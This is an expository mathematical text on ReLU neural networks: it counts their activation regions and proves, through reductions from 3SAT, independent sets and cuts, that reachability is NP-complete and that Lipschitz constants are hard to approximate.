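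The bottom row of the table is the opposite extreme, where the first weight matrix is surjective, meaning that $W_1x$ can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^n$. This requires linearly independent rows, and therefore at least as many inputs as first-layer units. For any combination of signs, we can pick a vector $z$ with those signs and solve $W_1x+b_1=z$ for the input. All $2^n$ first-layer patterns are therefore reachable, and for a network with one hidden layer the all-patterns bound is exact. Scaman and Virmaux use such a matrix in their hardness proof. The condition is easy to meet with images. For example, a layer of 100 units on 784 pixels meets it whenever its rows are linearly independent, and then has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ reachable patterns.

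In deeper layers, a unit's zero set is flat inside each region of the earlier layers but can change direction from one region to the next. Hanin and Rolnick call these sets "bent hyperplanes". Two of them can cross several times, which two straight lines can't do, so deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units.

We can still bound the count one layer at a time. If every hidden layer has at most $n$ units, the first makes at most on the order of $n^d$ regions for a fixed number $d$ of inputs. The second layer cuts each of these into at most on the order of $n^d$ pieces, and so on. A network with $\ell$ layers has $\ell-1$ hidden layers, so Froese and colleagues obtain a bound of order

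$$n^{(\ell-1)d}.$$

For two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, the layer-by-layer argument allows at most $1{,}276^2$ regions, or about 1.6 million, out of $2^{100}$ lists. The exponent contains both the input dimension and the depth, so the bound grows quickly with either. (A later section covers what this means for running times.)

Typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for networks with random weights and biases and under mild conditions, the average number of regions per unit volume has an upper bound that doesn't depend on depth. They also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two training images. The count was about half the square of the number of hidden units at the start of training and changed little over 20 epochs. For three hidden layers of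 20 units, that is about 1,800 regions, while the layer-by-layer bound allows $211^3$, or about 9.4 million. A network could have many more regions only if a typical unit switched on and off repeatedly as the input moved across the plane, which requires large or carefully coordinated weights.

These counts are only for two-dimensional slices, but the full input space of MNIST has 784 dimensions. When a network has fewer hidden units than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of patterns is no better than 2 to the power of the number of units. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the patterns a particular network can reach is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula, even with one hidden layer.

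### When only some states are known

The linear-programming test requires the state of every unit, but often we want to know about only a few. For example, we might ask whether a particular unit in the third hidden layer can ever switch on, or whether two units can be on together. Such a question specifies a partial pattern, and the answer is yes if at least one way of filling in the other states is reachable.

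In the three-layer example, suppose we ask whether units 4 and 6 can both be on. The other four units have 16 combinations of states. Each combination gives a full pattern that one linear program can test, and all 16 are unreachable. We could skip these tests here, because unit 4 needs $y>0$ and unit 6 needs $y<0$. With 50 unspecified units there are $2^{50}$ combinations, and there may be no such shortcut.

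Some partial patterns are still easy to check. If a pattern specifies only first-layer units, we can check it with one linear program, because their preactivations are affine in the input. More generally, we can ignore any unit that doesn't feed into the specified ones. The difficulty comes from unspecified units in earlier layers, because their states determine which affine function a later unit computes.

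A unit in the second hidden layer has a preactivation of the form

$$b+\sum_r w_r\max(0,a_r^\top x+b_r).$$

If none of the weights $w_r$ is positive, this function is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and one linear program can find it without searching over first-layer patterns. The program replaces each term $\max(0, a_r^\top x+b_r)$ with a variable $u_r$ that must be at least 0 and at least $a_r^\top x+b_r$. Wherever $w_r$ is negative, maximising makes $u_r$ as small as these constraints allow, so it equals the term it replaced. With weights of both signs, the function can have many separate peaks in different first-layer regions, and we learn little about the others by checking one.

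The expression above is also the output of a two-layer network, so deciding whether the unit can ever switch on is the same as deciding whether a two-layer network can ever have a positive output. Froese and colleagues call this the positivity problem. It is NP-hard, and the proof is in the next section.

A "yes" answer still has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repair the proof by using the states of the ReLU units instead. Once these are known, only a linear program remains, and a solvable linear program has a solution with polynomially many digits. It also follows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded by a constant, however many inputs there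 are, because the number of combinations of states to try is then bounded too.

### Restricting the admissible inputs

Computing a local Lipschitz constant over a box adds two inequalities to the linear program for each input coordinate. The box can also rule out most of the patterns. If only 10 of the 50 lines in the two-input example cross a given square, the square contains at most $1+10+45=56$ regions, compared with 1,276 in the whole plane.

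The 40 units whose lines miss the square keep the same state throughout it. We call a unit fixed if it is on for all admissible inputs or off for all of them. Many papers call such a unit stable. Each fixed unit halves the number of lists to consider. If 30 of 50 units are fixed, about a million lists remain instead of $10^{15}$.

For a first-layer unit and a box of inputs, we can check by hand whether the unit is fixed. If $x$ and $y$ are both between 0 and 1, the preactivation $x-2y+4$ is smallest at $x=0$, $y=1$, where it equals 2, so the unit is always on. Deeper units are harder to check. The 2023 paper *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* shows that deciding whether a unit is fixed over a given set of inputs is NP-hard in general. The proof adds a ReLU after a network's output, so the sign of the output determines whether the new unit is on or off.

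A cheaper method carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, layer by layer. Tsay (2026) describes this in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*: a unit whose lower bound is at least 0 is fixed on, and one whose upper bound is at most 0 is fixed off. Only the remaining units need a 0/1 variable in an exact search. The bounds are valid but can be loose, because the method treats each unit's range separately. Take a unit with preactivation

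$$\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)-1.5,\qquad -1\le x\le 1 .$$

This equals $|x|-1.5$, which is at most $-0.5$, so the unit is always off. But the method bounds the two maxima separately. Each can reach 1, so the method gives an upper bound of $1+1-1.5=0.5$ and can't establish that the unit is always off. Such errors accumulate with depth. They lengthen the later search but don't make its answer wrong.

*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact algorithm for finding every fixed unit. One input that turns a unit on and another that turns it off are enough to prove that it is not fixed, but proving that it is fixed requires ruling out every input that would change its state. The algorithm therefore starts by running the training data through the network and recording which states each unit takes. It then searches for inputs that produce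 states not yet seen, covering as many units as possible at once. When no such input exists, the units seen in only one state are fixed. On MNIST networks, this was typically 83 times faster than an earlier method that examined units one by one.

Serra and colleagues used the fixed units to shrink networks without changing their outputs on any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. They could remove about 20% of the units from MNIST classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights that did not reduce accuracy. In a network with 500 hidden units, removing a fifth would still leave 400 units and up to $2^{400}$ patterns. Restricting the inputs further, to a small box around one image, helps more because it can fix additional units, and any unit that was already fixed stays fixed.

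## Why reachability is NP-hard

Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve this problem quickly for every network, even if it avoids trying the patterns one by one. To prove this, we first need to state the problem precisely.

### The reachability problem

An instance of the reachability problem consists of a ReLU network, a list of linear inequalities on its input and a list of linear inequalities on its output, all with rational coefficients. The question is whether some input satisfies the first list and produces an output that satisfies the second. Either list may be empty.

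Questions about a single unit fit this form. To ask whether a unit can ever switch on, we cut the network off at that unit, treat its preactivation as the output, and require the output to be positive.

The problem comes from safety checks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property they checked was that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. A violation is an input that satisfies an inequality on the distance but makes the network rank some other advice higher. The property holds if no such input exists, so an answer of "no" to the reachability problem means the network satisfies the property.

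Many properties we would like to check can't be written as linear inequalities. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier. It would be extremely hard to define formally which images show a dog, but we can state that small changes to an image should not change its label.

### A short certificate for "yes"

To show that the problem is in NP, we need a short certificate for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate but did not bound how many digits it needs (see the previous section).

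With other activation functions, the number of digits can be an obstacle. If a unit could square its input, the condition $x^2=2$ would require an input with infinitely many digits. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that for some curved activation functions the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Nobody has shown that the polynomial problem is in NP. A proof that the ReLU problem is in NP therefore has to use the fact that ReLU's pieces are linear.

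Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, do this by taking the activation pattern as the certificate, which needs only one bit per ReLU unit. To check it, we introduce a variable $h_r$ for the output of each unit $r$ and write $z_r$ for its preactivation, which is an affine function of the variables in the previous layer. The equation $h_r=\max(0,z_r)$ then becomes

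$$z_r\ge 0,\ \ h_r=z_r \ \text{ if the pattern has } r \text{ on},\qquad z_r\le 0,\ \ h_r=0 \ \text{ if it has } r \text{ off}.$$

Together with the inequalities on the input and output, these constraints form a linear program. We never multiply the weight matrices together, so each weight appears unchanged and the size of the program grows only linearly with the size of the instance. Any solution gives an input that satisfies the inequalities, and any such input gives a solution for the pattern it produces, so the problem is in NP. If an inequality is strict, we can maximise the margin by which it holds, as in the linear-programming test for complete patterns.

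The input is a valid certificate after all, because every solvable instance has a solution with polynomially many digits. If a set of linear inequalities has a solution, it has one that is determined by turning some of the inequalities into equations and setting any leftover variables to zero. By Cramer's rule, each value in this solution is a ratio of two determinants. The determinant of a $k\times k$ matrix of $B$-bit integers is a sum of $k!$ products of $k$ entries, so its size is at most $k!\,2^{kB}$, which takes about $k(B+\log_2 k)$ bits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2022) derive this polynomial bound from a standard theorem on linear programs.

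The same proof works for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, if the certificate records which piece each unit uses. It also works if we join the inequalities by "or", since the certificate can record which alternative holds.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer studied networks evaluated in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic, with conditions on the bits of the numbers, and found that problem to be PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that such problems can be harder than those in NP.

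### From a formula to a network

To show that reachability is NP-hard, we translate 3SAT formulas into networks. We can reuse the earlier formula with four variables and three clauses:

$$(a \lor b \lor \lnot c) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor d) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot d).$$

In general there are $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, and each clause names three different variables. The network has one input $x_i$ per variable, and we want 1 to mean true and 0 to mean false. The inputs can be any real numbers, so the first hidden layer clips each one to the interval from 0 to 1:

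$$u_i=\max(0,x_i)-\max(0,x_i-1).$$

The value of a literal is $u_i$ for a plain variable and $1-u_i$ for a negated one. If $s_j$ is the sum of the three literals in clause $j$, the second hidden layer computes

$$C_j = 1-\max(0,\,1-s_j).$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum keeps a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once.

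These two parts are not enough. If we set every input to ½, every literal is ½ whether or not it is negated, so every clause has $s_j=1.5$ and $C_j=1$. Every formula would then look satisfiable. We therefore add a penalty for values between 0 and 1, which takes two more units per variable:

$$P(u)=\max(0,u-\tfrac12)+\max(0,\tfrac12-u)-\tfrac12=|u-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12 .$$

Between 0 and 1, this equals minus the distance from $u$ to the nearer end, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. The network's output is

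$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m C_j+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n P(u_i),\qquad \lambda>m .$$

Without the clipping, the penalty would become a reward outside the interval, because $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$ is positive there and grows without limit.

For the example formula we can take $\lambda=4$:

| $a,\,b,\,c,\,d$ | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_3$ | Penalty | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
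| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −8 | −5 |

The first row satisfies the formula and gives an output of 3. The second violates the middle clause. In the third row, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.3 adds 0.3 to that clause's value but increases the penalty by 1.2.

For any input, rounding one of the $u_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. Suppose the rounding moves $u_i$ by a distance $\delta$. Each clause contains the variable at most once, so each $C_j$ falls by at most $\delta$, and the sum of the clauses falls by at most $m\delta$. The penalty term rises by $\lambda\delta$, which is more than $m\delta$. We can therefore round all the variables one after another without lowering the output. Every $u_i$ is then 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and the output is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies.

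The largest output of the network is therefore the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. It is $m$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $m-1$ if it is not. For instance, we can form eight clauses from three variables that each contain all three, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Every assignment violates exactly one of these clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable and its network has a maximum output of 7.

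The reachability instance puts no condition on the input and requires an output of at least $m$. The network has $4n+m$ hidden units, or 800 for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. Building it takes one pass through the formula, so reachability is NP-hard.

Because of the gap of 1, the threshold doesn't need to be exact. Anything above $m-1$ and up to $m$ works, so an algorithm that computed the maximum with an error of less than ½ would still decide the formula. We can also put one more ReLU unit at the end,

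$$\max\bigl(0,\,F(x)-m+\tfrac12\bigr),$$

which can switch on exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Since $F$ is continuous, this unit then stays on throughout a small region around the satisfying input, which will matter for slopes.

### The first proof and its repairs

The network above is an illustration, and the published gadgets differ from it. (A gadget is a small part of a network that carries out one step of a reduction.) Katz and colleagues gave the first proof in an appendix to the *Reluplex* paper. They used the same formulas for negation and for clauses, and required the clauses to add up to $m$. Their way of keeping the inputs near 0 or 1 was different. For a small number $\varepsilon$, they restricted $x$ to the interval from 0 to 1 and computed

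$$\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\varepsilon),$$

requiring the result to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They claimed that this holds only if $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1.

The claim is false. As Sälzer and Lange point out, the input $x=2\varepsilon$ gives 0, which satisfies the condition. In fact, for any $\varepsilon$ up to ½, every $x$ between 0 and 1 satisfies it. We can therefore set every input to ½ again, and the reduction would classify every formula as satisfiable.

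Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$ and require it to be exactly 0. This is the penalty function from the illustration, but each variable's gadget has its own output and condition, so the network needs neither clipping nor a factor $\lambda$. The construction above adds everything into one output, which takes more care but gives a single number with a gap.

Katz and colleagues also corrected their gadget in an extended version of their paper, published in 2021, by requiring its output to be at least $\varepsilon/2$, which forces $x$ to be within $\varepsilon/2$ of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange note that the extended version still uses the input as the certificate without bounding the input's length.

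Ruan and colleagues published another reduction from 3SAT, which used the sign of a number to stand for true or false. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the theorem, but they objected to its proofs. Their objection to this one is that addition can change a number's sign. Adding 2 to −3 and −1, for example, gives −1 and 1, so a network can treat two numbers that both stand for "false" differently.

### One hidden layer is enough

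The illustrative network has two hidden layers. Sälzer and Lange show that one is enough if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Their network computes

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl|x_i-\tfrac12\bigr|-\sum_{j=1}^m\max(0,\,1-s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is again the sum of the literals in clause $j$, now taken directly from the inputs. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so there are $2n+m$ hidden units and a single output. The question is whether $y$ can equal $n/2$.

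The first sum is at most $n/2$ and equals $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and for 0/1 inputs it is zero only if every clause holds. So $y=n/2$ exactly when the inputs form a satisfying assignment.

A gap of 1 appears here too. Suppose the formula has no solution, and let $\delta_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Rounding the inputs gives an assignment that violates some clause $j$. All three of its literals round down to 0, so $s_j$ is the sum of the $\delta_i$ for its three variables. The first sum is at most $n/2 - s_j$ and the second is at least $1 - s_j$, so $y$ is at most $n/2 - 1$.

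This nearly settles the positivity problem from the previous section, which asks whether a two-layer network can ever have a positive output. The remaining difference is that positivity allows any input at all. We can remove the restriction on the inputs with two more units per variable:

$$f(x)=y+\tfrac12-\tfrac n2-(m+1)\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl[\max(0,-x_i)+\max(0,x_i-1)\bigr].$$

Suppose $x_i$ lies outside the interval $[0,1]$ by a distance $t$, and we move it to the nearer end. The term $|x_i-\tfrac12|$ falls by $t$, the clause terms lower the output by at most $mt$, and the new terms raise it by $(m+1)t$. The output therefore does not fall, so it reaches its maximum at a point where every input is between 0 and 1. This maximum is $\tfrac12$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $-\tfrac12$ if it isn't. Deciding whether a two-layer network has a positive output for some input is therefore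 NP-hard.

The same holds for deciding whether a unit in the second hidden layer can ever switch on, because $f$ can be that unit's preactivation.

### Simple weights, few connections and narrow layers

The networks so far use a few specific weights, such as −1, ½ and 1, so one might hope that other weights avoid the problem. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability stays NP-hard if every weight and bias is one of $-c$, 0 and $d$, for any fixed positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$. Their gadget for separating true from false is

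$$d-c\max(0,-cx)-c\max(0,dx),$$

which is zero only at $x=1/c$ and $x=-d/c^2$. With $c=2$ and $d=3$, for example, true is ½ and false is −¾. They use two inputs per variable, one the negative of the other, to make up for the missing weights.

The problem remains NP-hard even without the weight 0, using only the values $-c$ and $c$, provided that the conditions may relate several inputs to each other. For example, a condition can require two inputs to add up to zero, and then giving both the weight $c$ has the same effect as giving both the weight 0. So limiting a network to two or three weight values does not make reachability easy in the worst case.

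Sparse connections don't help either. In networks that may also contain identity units, which pass their preactivation on unchanged, the problem is NP-hard even if each ReLU unit has only one nonzero incoming weight. The identity units add up the literals of each clause, and the output conditions check the sums. Without identity units, two nonzero incoming weights per unit are enough. Sälzer and Lange then evaluate a clause in steps:

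$$\max\bigl(0,\,1-\max\bigl(0,\,\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2)-x_3\bigr)\bigr).$$

The innermost unit is 1 if the first two literals are both false. The next unit is 1 only if all three are false, and the outermost unit flips that value, giving 1 if at least one literal is true.

All these reductions use at least one input per variable. Bournez and colleagues study networks with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and very narrow hidden layers. For these networks, reachability takes polynomial time with one unit per layer and is NP-complete with four. The cases of two and three units are open.

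Their reduction packs a whole assignment into the digits of $x$. Binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network is continuous and so cannot jump from 0 to 1 at $x=\tfrac12$, where the first binary digit changes. Bournez and colleagues write $x$ in base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes

$$\tfrac14+\tfrac3{16}+\tfrac1{64}=\tfrac{29}{64}.$$

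If the first digit is 1, $x$ lies between ¼ and ½, and if it is 3, $x$ lies between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can change value in the gap between these intervals. The network processes one digit at a time, so the number of layers grows with the formula but their width doesn't.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 do not encode an assignment, so this network also needs a way to rule those numbers out. The reduction uses a gadget two units wide that, repeated $n$ times, gives zero only very close to the $2^n$ valid codes. The gadget has to be precise because the layers that evaluate the clauses can magnify a small error by a factor exponential in $mn$. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also proves NP-completeness at width 4, for networks with four inputs, by having the layers simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

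### The number of ReLU units

Reachability remains NP-hard when the depth, the width or the weights are restricted separately. Sälzer and Lange attribute the hardness to the number of ReLU units. A network with only identity units computes one affine function, so a single linear program decides reachability for it. Each ReLU unit adds a choice between two affine functions.

Reachability takes polynomial time for any fixed number $k$ of ReLU units, because solving one linear program per pattern takes $2^k$ times a polynomial in the size of the instance. Reachability is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in $k$, meaning that the exponential part of the running time depends on $k$ alone. The running time also stays polynomial if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the instance size.

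In the reductions, $k$ grows with the formula. The one-hidden-layer network has $2n+m$ units in its single layer, while the narrow network of Bournez and colleagues spreads its units over many layers. Limiting both the depth and the number of inputs gives a polynomial-time algorithm, because Froese and colleagues' bound implies that there are only polynomially many regions to check.

The exponential count is only a worst case. Each aircraft network has 300 ReLU units, giving up to $2^{300} \approx 2\times10^{90}$ activation patterns, but Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of these networks. Their algorithm solves the linear constraints first and fixes a unit as active or inactive only when necessary. In their experiments, it could ignore many of the units.

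## From reachability to the Lipschitz constant

Scaling one unit turns the reachability proof into a proof about slopes. The previous section fed the output $F$ of the 3SAT network into a final ReLU unit that can switch on exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with $m$ clauses, we multiply that unit's output by a positive number $\alpha$:

$$S(x)=\alpha\max\bigl(0,\,F(x)-m+\tfrac12\bigr).$$

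### A switch that controls the slope

If no assignment satisfies the formula, the final unit never switches on, $S$ is zero everywhere, and its Lipschitz constant is 0.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, $F$ equals $m$ there and $S$ equals $\alpha/2$. If one variable then moves a distance $\delta$ from 0 or 1 towards ½, the penalty lowers $F$ by $\lambda\delta$. The clauses can't increase to offset this because each already has its maximum value of 1, so the unit is off by the time $\delta$ reaches $1/(2\lambda)$. Since the output falls by $\alpha/2$ over a distance of at most $1/(2\lambda)$, the Lipschitz constant is at least $\alpha\lambda$.

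In the earlier example with three clauses and $\lambda=4$, setting $a$ and $c$ to true and $b$ and $d$ to false gives $F=3$. As $c$ falls from 1, the penalty lowers $F$ at a rate of 4 and the middle clause at a rate of 1. So $S$ drops from $\alpha/2$ to 0 as $c$ goes from 1 to 0.9, with a slope of $5\alpha$. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses on three variables, $F$ never exceeds 7 and the switch turns on only above 7.5, so the network is constant for every $\alpha$.

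We can't use the all-patterns bound to distinguish the two cases. It is at least $\alpha(\lambda-m)$ for every formula, because it includes patterns with the final unit on even if no input produces them.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximated the Lipschitz constant $L$ within a factor $K$, always returning a number between $L$ and $KL$. On these networks it would return 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and a positive number if it is satisfiable, so it would solve 3SAT. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network within any finite factor, even one that grows with the size of the network.

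Allowing an absolute error doesn't make the problem easier either. Suppose an algorithm's answer is always within $E$ of the true constant. If we choose $\alpha$ so that $\alpha\lambda>2E$, the answer is at most $E$ for unsatisfiable formulas and more than $E$ for satisfiable ones.

$S$ has four layers, but three are enough. The previous section also gave a one-hidden-layer network $f$ whose largest output is ½ if the formula is satisfiable and at most −½ if it is not. The network $\alpha\max(0,f(x))$ has the same properties as $S$ but only two hidden layers.

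We can't save another layer this way, because it is easy to tell whether a two-layer network is zero everywhere. Each hidden unit bends the function along its own hyperplane, and only units that share a hyperplane can cancel each other's bends. We can therefore add up the bends on each hyperplane. If they all cancel, the function is affine, and checking one region is enough to tell whether it is zero everywhere. Computing the exact constant of a two-layer network is still NP-hard, as the next section explains.

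### Is the gap an artefact of zero?

One might object that the proof relies on a technicality, since any positive number is infinitely larger than 0. A network that ignores its input doesn't need a robustness certificate, and a good approximation might still exist for every network that isn't constant.

To test this, we can add a new input $t$ and pass it straight to the output:

$$G(x,t)=t+\alpha\max\bigl(0,\,F(x)-m+\tfrac12\bigr).$$

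Two ReLU units in each hidden layer carry $t$ forward, since $t=\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $G(x,t)=t$ and the constant is 1. If it is satisfiable, the constant is still at least $\alpha\lambda$. Choosing $\alpha$ larger than $K$ therefore rules out approximation within a factor of $K$, even for networks whose constant is nonzero.

The ratio can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the network. For example, the number $\alpha=2^{1000}$ takes only about a thousand bits to write down. A deep network can have a ratio this large without any large weights. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on unchanged, so a chain of 1,000 single-unit layers, each with weight 2, multiplies the switch's output by $2^{1000}$.

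We could also add the switch to a function much more complicated than $t$. Froese and colleagues add a network that may or may not be zero everywhere to a given function to show that it is hard to decide whether a network computes that function. Their result holds for any function that a network of the same depth can compute and that we can construct quickly. If we replace $t$ with a trained classifier whose Lipschitz constant is $L_0$, the sum has Lipschitz constant $L_0$ if the switch can't turn on and at least $\alpha\lambda-L_0$ if it can. Sampling is unlikely to reveal which case holds. If only one of the $2^{100}$ assignments to 100 variables satisfies the formula, a search that tries assignments at random will almost certainly miss it.

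The steep unit that Kuang and colleagues attach to an earlier unit's value $z$ is a close relative of the switch. Its output is

$$\alpha\max\bigl(0,\ \overline z-\underline z-\max(0,\,z-\underline z)\bigr).$$

which changes only while $z$ is between $\underline z$ and $\overline z$. Their example demonstrates how much can depend on the range of $z$, but not that the range is hard to find. The 3SAT network supplies the missing part. Let $z=F(x)$, $\underline z=m-\tfrac12$ and $\overline z=m$. If the formula is unsatisfiable, $F$ stays below the interval and the unit always outputs $\alpha/2$. If it is satisfiable, $F$ rises through the interval and the output falls to zero.

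### Independent sets and moderate weights

Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that the problem remains hard without the huge weight or the extra depth. Their networks have three layers, no weight larger than 1 in the basic construction, and a Lipschitz constant that is never zero.

They start from the maximum independent set problem. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and the problem asks for the size of the largest one. The network has one input per vertex and clips each input to the interval from −1 to 1:

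$$\psi(x)=\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x-1)-1.$$

A value near 1 puts the vertex in the set, and a value near −1 leaves it out. For a vertex $i$ with $d_i$ neighbours, the second hidden layer contains a unit with preactivation

$$I_i(x)=\psi(x_i)-\sum_{j\text{ next to }i}\psi(x_j)-(d_i+1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The first $d_i+1$ terms add up to at most $d_i+1$. The unit can therefore switch on only if each of these terms is within $\varepsilon$ of its maximum, which means that vertex $i$ is in the set and all its neighbours are out. Two adjacent vertices can't both have their units on, so the vertices whose units are on form an independent set.

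The output is

$$h(x)=\sum_i\frac{\max(0,I_i(x))}{d_i+1}.$$

Where the clipping has slope 1, each active unit adds a slope vector with $d_i+1$ nonzero entries of size $1/(d_i+1)$, whose absolute values add up to 1. These vectors don't cancel, because only vertex $i$'s unit can contribute to coordinate $i$ when $x_i$ is near 1, and every contribution to it is negative when $x_i$ is near −1. The absolute values of the entries in the total slope vector therefore add up to the number of active units. This sum is the vector's $L_1$ norm, which is dual to the $L_\infty$ input norm, so the $L_\infty$ Lipschitz constant equals the size of the largest independent set.

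For a path of three vertices, the largest independent set consists of the two ends. Their units have slope vectors $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$ and $(0,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their sum is $(\tfrac12,-1,\tfrac12)$, and the absolute values of its entries add up to 2.

For the $L_1$ input norm, the Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest single entry of the slope vector. Jordan and Dimakis add one more input, which must also be near 1 before any of the vertex units can switch on, and scale the output so that each active unit adds ½ to the slope in that input. The Lipschitz constant is then half the size of the largest independent set. Turning on all $n$ vertex units would give a slope of $n/2$ for any graph, but a single edge makes that pattern unreachable.

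Approximating the size of the largest independent set in a graph with $n$ vertices within a factor of $n^{1-c}$ is hard for every constant $c>0$, and the reduction carries this result over. This is almost the strongest hardness result possible, because the largest independent set has between 1 and $n$ vertices, so an algorithm that always returns $n$ is within a factor of $n$.

Sources disagree on the assumption behind the theorem. Jordan and Dimakis state it under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Luo and colleagues repeat this, while Froese and colleagues describe the same result as NP-hardness, which requires only P ≠ NP. The weaker assumption is enough. The translation from graphs to networks takes polynomial time and assumes nothing, so the theorem needs only what the result about independent sets needs. David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating independent sets within $n^{1-c}$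 is NP-hard. (The switch gives a stronger conclusion from P ≠ NP in any case.)

The meaning of "near-linear" depends on what $d$ measures. The theorem gives the factor as $d^{1-c}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, but the accompanying text defines $d$ as the encoding size of the network, and Froese and colleagues report the result that way. The reduction supports the result only when $d$ is the number of inputs. A graph with few edges always has a large independent set, so an $n$-vertex graph for which approximation within a factor near $n$ is hard must have close to $n^2$ edges. Each edge needs its own weights, so a factor near $n$ is only about the square root of the encoding size.

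### From positive cuts to every norm

The result that rules out every approximation factor comes from the positivity problem, which asks whether a network ever has a positive output. The previous section used a reduction from 3SAT to prove that this problem is NP-hard for two-layer networks. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) gives a different proof that uses a network without biases.

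Their starting point is a graph with an integer weight, possibly negative, on each edge. Dividing the vertices into two groups cuts the edges between the groups, and the question is whether some division cuts edges with a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

$$\varphi(x)=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}w_{ij}\bigl[\max(0,x_i-x_j)+\max(0,x_j-x_i)\bigr]=\sum_{\text{edges }ij}w_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j| .$$

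If every input is 0 or 1, an edge contributes its weight exactly when its ends are in different groups, so the output is the weight of the cut.

For other inputs, the output can combine the weights of several cuts. Take a triangle with weights $w_{12}=2$, $w_{13}=-3$ and $w_{23}=1$, and the input $(0.2,\,1,\,0.5)$. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 separates vertex 1 from the others, which is a cut of weight −1. Any threshold between 0.5 and 1 separates vertex 2, a cut of weight 3. Multiplying each cut's weight by the length of its interval and adding the results gives $0.3\times(-1)+0.5\times3=1.2$, which matches the formula for $\varphi$. In general, the output is a sum of cut weights with nonnegative coefficients, so it can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

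Adding one ReLU unit gives the three-layer network $\max(0,\varphi(x))$, which is zero everywhere if no cut has positive weight and has a positive Lipschitz constant otherwise. Froese and colleagues use this step to exclude approximation within any factor, for every $L_p$ norm and for three or more layers. One construction covers all the norms because the zero vector has length zero in each of them, whereas Jordan and Dimakis had to modify their network to go from one norm to another. (The September 2026 revision of the paper builds its positivity networks from a problem about cliques instead, to keep the number of inputs small. A later section explains why this matters.)

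The same gap affects the largest output of a network. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025) state in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that their results rule out approximating the largest output within a constant factor in polynomial time.

Approximating local Lipschitz constants is also as hard in the worst case as approximating global ones. The network has no biases, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies $\varphi$ by the same number. If $\varphi$ is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive arbitrarily close to the origin, with the same slope. We can add biases to move the origin to any point $z$, which gives $\max(0,\varphi(x-z))$. The local Lipschitz constant of this function over any ball around $z$ equals its global constant. Froese, Grillo and Skutella use this shift to prove that checking an upper bound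 on a two-layer network's output is hard over any fixed set of inputs that contains a ball.

Kuang and colleagues write that local Lipschitz constants are computable in polynomial time for sufficiently small radii. This holds around a typical point, because a small enough ball lies inside a single activation region, where the slope is easy to compute. That reasoning does not apply here, because every first-layer hidden unit in the shifted network has preactivation zero at $z$. Every ball around $z$ meets all of that layer's regions, so no radius is small enough to keep the ball inside one region.

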